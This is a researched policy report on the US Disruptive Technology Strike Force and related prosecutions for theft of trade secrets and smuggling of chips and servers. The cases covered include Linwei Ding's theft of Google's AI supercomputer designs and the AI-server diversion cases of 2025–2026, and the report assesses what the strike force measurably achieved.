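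Gong worked for the company that developed the missile sensors for only a few months in 2023. Between about 30 March and 26 April he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices, including more than 1,800 after he accepted a job with a main competitor, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The FBI also found that he had applied repeatedly to Chinese state talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, while working for other American technology companies. In one email he wrote that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes, because he worked for an American defence company. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in July 2025, and in November a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $100,000. The department's account of the sentence does not mention any transfer of the missile-sensor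 files to China.

Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian and German national living in China, sold battery-making equipment based on the trade secrets of an American electric-vehicle company. In September 2023, undercover agents posing as buyers who wanted to make batteries on Long Island met his business partner at a Las Vegas trade show. Two months later, Pflugbeil sent them a 66-page proposal for a production line costing over $15 million, including at least half a dozen drawings with the company's secret information. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in December 2024 to 24 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* identifies this as a strike force case. Battery production can be counted as advanced manufacturing, one of the strike force's original fields, but the department's security argument was largely about competition from Chinese carmakers.

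Song Wu's case fits the original purpose better. Song was an engineer at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, an aerospace and defence group. Prosecutors alleged that he set up email accounts in the names of real American researchers and engineers, then wrote to their colleagues asking for software or source code. His targets included people at NASA, the armed forces and universities in six states. Some of the software simulates how air flows around an object, which is useful in designing missiles. The Justice Department had worried about this kind of help with weapons design calculations when the strike force was launched. The charges, unsealed in September 2024 while Song was still at large, were 14 counts each of wire fraud and aggravated identity theft.

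### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the first indictment, he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022. He pasted material into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This got past Google's system for preventing data leaks. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

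Weeks after the copying started, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings with its potential investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, without telling Google. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023 he allegedly let a colleague scan his access badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be working there while he was in China.

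The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024) says that the department coordinated this case through the strike force and that the Commerce Department was investigating alongside the FBI. In the release, Monaco promised to pursue anyone who took disruptive technologies, "especially AI", for unlawful export. But all four charges were for theft of trade secrets rather than export violations.

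This case concerned AI chips more directly than any of the others. The stolen material described Google's Tensor Processing Units, which are AI chips it designed itself, and its systems built on graphics processing units. It also covered a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. Such secrets could be worth far more than a shipment of smuggled processors, but they are harder to use, because a start-up with the designs would still need engineers, money and a factory able to make the chips.

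In February 2025, after the change of administration, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The government relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

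The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August of that year, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

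On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also had to pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Amy Miller, MLex, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The prison term was half of Pflugbeil's and about a quarter of Gong's.

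Ding is appealing. Meanwhile, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) dates the sanctions to October 2026. The department could sanction those companies without proving economic espionage to a jury.

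### A chipmaking machine outside the count

The table above leaves out the case of Lin Chen, a Chinese national whom federal agents arrested in Chicago in April 2024 over the export of a machine for processing silicon wafers. Neither the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme* (2024) nor its *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine* (2024) mentions the strike force, and BIS's review of 2024 lists the guilty plea separately from the strike force's results. The case otherwise closely resembles a strike force case, since BIS, the FBI and HSI investigated it together and prosecutors in Northern California brought it with NSD.

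The machine, a DTX-150 made by Dynatex in Santa Rosa, California, cuts wafers into individual chips. The buyer was Chengdu GaStone, which had been on the Entity List since August 2014. Chen admitted arranging the sale in December 2015 in the name of a Nanjing trading company, knowing that GaStone could not receive the machine without a licence. A grand jury indicted Chen in December 2020, more than two years before the strike force began. Chen pleaded guilty in October 2024 to one violation of IEEPA, with sentencing set for January 2025.

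Counting this case would not make the strike force's record look much more focused on AI. GaStone was building a factory for microwave chips, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Electrical Engineer Gets 5 Years for Chinese Component Conspiracy*. These chips handle radio signals in equipment such as radar and missile guidance systems.

### Why there were so few AI cases

Timing is part of the explanation, because the controls on AI chips were only four months old when the strike force began, and export cases can take years. Some of the charges announced in 2024 concerned conduct that had ended in 2019 or 2021. Prosecutions for diverting AI servers to China followed in 2025 and 2026. But delay can't explain everything, because prosecutors charged Ding ten months after his last alleged upload and Gong within a year of his dismissal. Investigators could move quickly when an employer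 had records of what an employee had copied, but a server that had passed through a chain of foreign resellers was probably much harder to trace.

Monaco's priority was also broader than export enforcement. Compliance Week's *All Disruptive Technology Strike Force articles* summarises her as saying that the Justice Department would seek stiffer penalties where the misuse of AI made a crime more dangerous. That policy could apply to fraud committed with an AI tool, and would not increase the number of chip-smuggling cases.

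BIS's 2024 review credits the strike force with two results outside the courts: a penalty on TE Connectivity over low-level items, and the nomination of 22 parties to the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to improve China's abilities in quantum technology.

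## What it achieved, and what became of it after January 2025

Both of those results date from 2024. For the first year, the Department of Justice had reported Temporary Denial Orders against 29 entities, contributions to the Entity List and the Treasury's main sanctions list, and a series of meetings with companies. Together with the charges, these make up most of the public evidence of what the strike force achieved. They show that the agencies were active, but it is hard to tell how much technology they kept from China, Russia or Iran. The strike force's later history is also unclear. The latest known official use of its name was in April 2025. Its member agencies have since brought much larger cases over AI chips, but there is no clear sign that the strike force was involved.

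### Results outside the courts

The 29 entities under denial orders included airlines, freight forwarders and defence companies. A denial order can stop exports that a prosecution would only punish later, but its effect depends on the target. An airline that flies American aircraft needs a steady supply of parts and can't change its identity as easily as a trading company can. The total of 29 does not distinguish between these kinds of target, and the department did not say whether it included renewals of older orders.

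The department gave no number for the two lists, and claimed only that the strike force had contributed to the listing of "numerous parties". The Treasury's list is harsher because it freezes a party's assets in the United States and bars Americans from almost all dealings with it. Either listing can end sales by an honest exporter who knows the customer's real name, which the Colorado manufacturer in the Bogonikolos case did not. BIS's figure of 22 quantum-related parties is more informative because it is specific to a country and a technology, but it counts nominations rather than listings.

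The department listed no fines for the strike force's first year and did not credit it with BIS's record penalty on Seagate. The fine on TE Connectivity appears to be the only one that official accounts credit to the strike force. The company reported the exports itself, so the fine is weak evidence of the strike force's ability to detect violations.

Outreach is the hardest of these activities to assess. Officials held events for companies in Boston, Houston and Phoenix, met compliance staff and technical experts at technology firms, research institutions and defence contractors, and toured the country's largest and third-largest commercial ports. Exporters who learned to recognise suspicious orders may have refused them, but those refusals would not appear in any official total. Companies disclosed more of their own violations in this period, but the change BIS made to its penalty policy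 in April 2023 is at least as likely a cause as outreach.

### What the case count can measure

Officials reported that the number of cases had grown to 26 by the end of 2024. But charges often come after the goods have left the country, and sometimes after they have been used in a war.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Hossein Akbari and Reza Amidi, who ran the Iranian company Rah Roshd, with conspiring to obtain American parts for military drones. According to the Justice Department's *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*, the scheme went back to January 2020. The two men allegedly posed as other companies, in one case using an email address that misspelt a real firm's name, and paid a Chinese motor supplier through at least three shell companies in the United Arab Emirates. In September 2022 the Ukrainian air force shot down an Iranian-made Mohajer-6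 drone that Russia was using. It contained parts from several American companies, including one in Brooklyn.

Charging the two men, who remained at large, could not bring those parts back. The same day, the Treasury announced sanctions on six entities and two people in Iran, the Emirates and China. These may have had more practical effect, since they could make it harder for the network to pay its suppliers. In the Arizona case, by contrast, the government detained several shipments of aircraft brakes before they left the country. The total number of prosecutions does not reflect such differences, because each case counts as one.

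A rising total is also ambiguous, because investigators may be catching a larger share of smugglers or there may be more smuggling. Telling these apart would require an estimate of undetected smuggling.

The strike force may not deserve full credit for the cases it counts. Steptoe judged that the first five generally came from investigations older than the strike force, and KleptoCapture was involved in half of the first-year total. The same agencies also worked together on Lin Chen's prosecution, which officials did not credit to the strike force. A better test would compare export prosecutions before and after February 2023, or in districts with and without a cell. The official totals allow neither comparison because they cover only the strike force's own cases.

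When announcing the first five cases, Olsen acknowledged that some technology would still get through. "We're not going to get to zero," he said, according to CyberScoop's *Justice and Commerce Department ‘strike force’ target theft of quantum, autonomous technologies*. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what reduction would count as success. Olsen pointed to the harm done to Russia's economy and military readiness, which he attributed to the United States and its allies together. Any such harm would reflect the whole range of sanctions and trade restrictions, so it can't be used to measure the strike force's own effect.

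Axelrod described a more modest aim at the same event. He wanted these cases "right at the top of their pile", apparently meaning investigators' and prosecutors' caseloads. The departments could have tested this by publishing how long prosecutors took to act on BIS's cases, or how many they declined, but the first-year account includes neither figure.

### Assessments by outsiders

Steptoe's 2024 review covered the 14 cases from the first year, the kinds of charges in them and the administrative measures. The firm concluded that the strike force had "certainly disrupted procurement networks", but it did not try to measure how badly or for how long.

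Steptoe's more useful argument is that better policing cannot remove some limits. "No amount of DOJ enforcement is going to 'win' the race to AI," the firm wrote. Prosecutors do not control how new technologies develop or what allied governments restrict. The firm thought it would probably be impossible to persuade most American allies to adopt controls as broad as Washington's. Even the 39 countries that had largely aligned their controls on Russia differed significantly in their ability to enforce them.

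On this view, prosecutions are useful partly as demonstrations that support diplomacy. The agreements with Japan and South Korea fit that purpose to some extent, but they provided for information sharing and did not commit the three countries to common controls.

Three lawyers at the firm Pryor Cashman were more positive in September 2025. Their New York Law Journal article, *In the ‘Strike Zone’*, presents the strike force as an example of effective coordination among agencies, noting that NASA's inspector general and Customs and Border Protection helped with the cases announced in September 2024. They too relied on the announced cases, of which they counted at least 20, and observed that the government had stopped some of the exports but not others. They did not give a count of each, which would have been a better measure than the number of charges. Both law firms advise companies on export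 controls, so they had some commercial reason to present the strike force as formidable.

Neither review had data on how much technology got through. Both based their favourable judgements on the number and variety of the cases, which is largely the same evidence the departments had published about themselves.

GAO criticized workforce planning across BIS, not the cells specifically. The shortage of agents still limited the cells, because they could pair BIS agents with prosecutors but could not increase the number of agents.

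### The orders of February 2025

On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pamela Bondi issued memoranda that disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture and the National Security Division's corporate enforcement unit. She did not disband the strike force, but it lost KleptoCapture, its partner in the Russian cases, which were its largest group.

Priorities were also changing. At BIS's 2025 conference on export controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called China a "relentless threat". The New York Law Journal article quotes an observer there who found enforcement against China "hot, Russia not so much". Russia was the final destination in over half of the strike force's cases, according to the article, and in nine of the 21 cases in the table above. By either count, much of the strike force's past work now had less political support.

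The charges against Akbari and Amidi came eight weeks after Bondi's orders. When the Justice Department announced them, it said the strike force had coordinated the day's actions and described it, in the present tense, as jointly led by the two departments. So the strike force outlived KleptoCapture, at least for a time. The case also suited the new administration, because President Trump had ordered a maximum-pressure campaign against Iran on 4 February.

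It is less certain whether the strike force kept operating after that. The Pryor Cashman lawyers wrote in September 2025 that it "remains in operation", but the only recent activity they cited was the April case. In November the Justice Department announced Gong's sentence without mentioning the strike force, although it had counted his case among the first-year results. Officials may have left out a standard paragraph, so the omission does not prove that the strike force had closed.

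The strike force apparently had no statute or budget line of its own, so closing it might not leave a clear record. The departments could have let it lapse just by no longer using the name. BIS's request for many new enforcement agents for fiscal year 2027 suggests that the administration wanted more export enforcement, whatever it intended for the strike force.

### The AI-server cases of 2025 and 2026

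Steptoe had expected prosecutions to follow the tightest export controls, including those on semiconductors and AI. A series of cases over AI chips began a few months after the last known use of the strike force's name.

In August 2025 the government charged two Chinese nationals over exports by the company ALX Solutions. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*, the company had sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients had paid for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. When the payer is not the recipient, investigators can have evidence inside the United States even if they cannot follow the goods abroad.

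That November, agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2025) describes an alleged scheme to send controlled Nvidia processors to China through other countries, using false paperwork and fake contracts. Operation Gatekeeper, another investigation into smuggled Nvidia chips, followed a month later. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* credits that work to field offices of BIS, the FBI and HSI, the three agencies whose agents made up the original cells.

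The largest of these cases by far involves servers worth billions of dollars. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in the Southern District of New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with an American server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The indictment does not name the company, but Kovar (2026) identifies it as Supermicro in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive.

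The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled these servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

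Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That is more than 100 times the amount Russian airlines sent to Patsulya's company for aircraft parts, yet the two cases would count equally in a tally of cases.

The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department. The manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025. Before a later Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with the sales records could have mistaken the dummies for the real servers.

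The New York prosecutors thanked the FBI, BIS and NSD's export-control section, but did not mention the strike force. In the Justice Department's Washington announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), John Eisenberg, who held Olsen's former post, promised that NSD would keep enforcing export controls to protect the American advantage in chips.

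Prosecutors in the Northern District of Georgia also announced chip-smuggling charges that month, and the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* includes a statement from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which had joined the strike force in 2024. In June, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

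On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. According to Kovar, Lui and others allegedly sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted buyers and destinations. For one order, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Someone else in the scheme later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

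Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. This is strange because shipping companies normally carry servers for other people and have little reason to buy them.

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) includes statements from NSD, the prosecutors in Los Angeles, the FBI, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS. Eisenberg and David Peters, who succeeded Olsen and Axelrod, both commented, but neither mentioned the strike force. It is unclear whether the strike force played a part in the case.

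The agencies and districts in the Liaw and Lui cases had all belonged to the strike force, so the cooperation it promoted continued in some form, though BIS and the FBI had also worked together before 2023. Lui's alleged exports took place while the strike force had a cell in Los Angeles. That cell may have started the investigation that led to his arrest, or may have missed the shipments.

The day after prosecutors unsealed the charges against Liaw, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, urged BIS and the FBI to cooperate more closely against smuggling (FDD, 2026). The strike force had joined the two agencies for much the same purpose three years earlier. But FDD was criticising chip controls as a whole, and it put part of the blame on the law, which controls only exports and so lets Chinese companies operating in the United States freely buy advanced chips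 there. According to FDD, this encourages smuggling and limits what prosecutors can charge. Liaw's alleged scheme did not need that loophole, because the buyer was in Southeast Asia and the central lie was about where the servers would go next.
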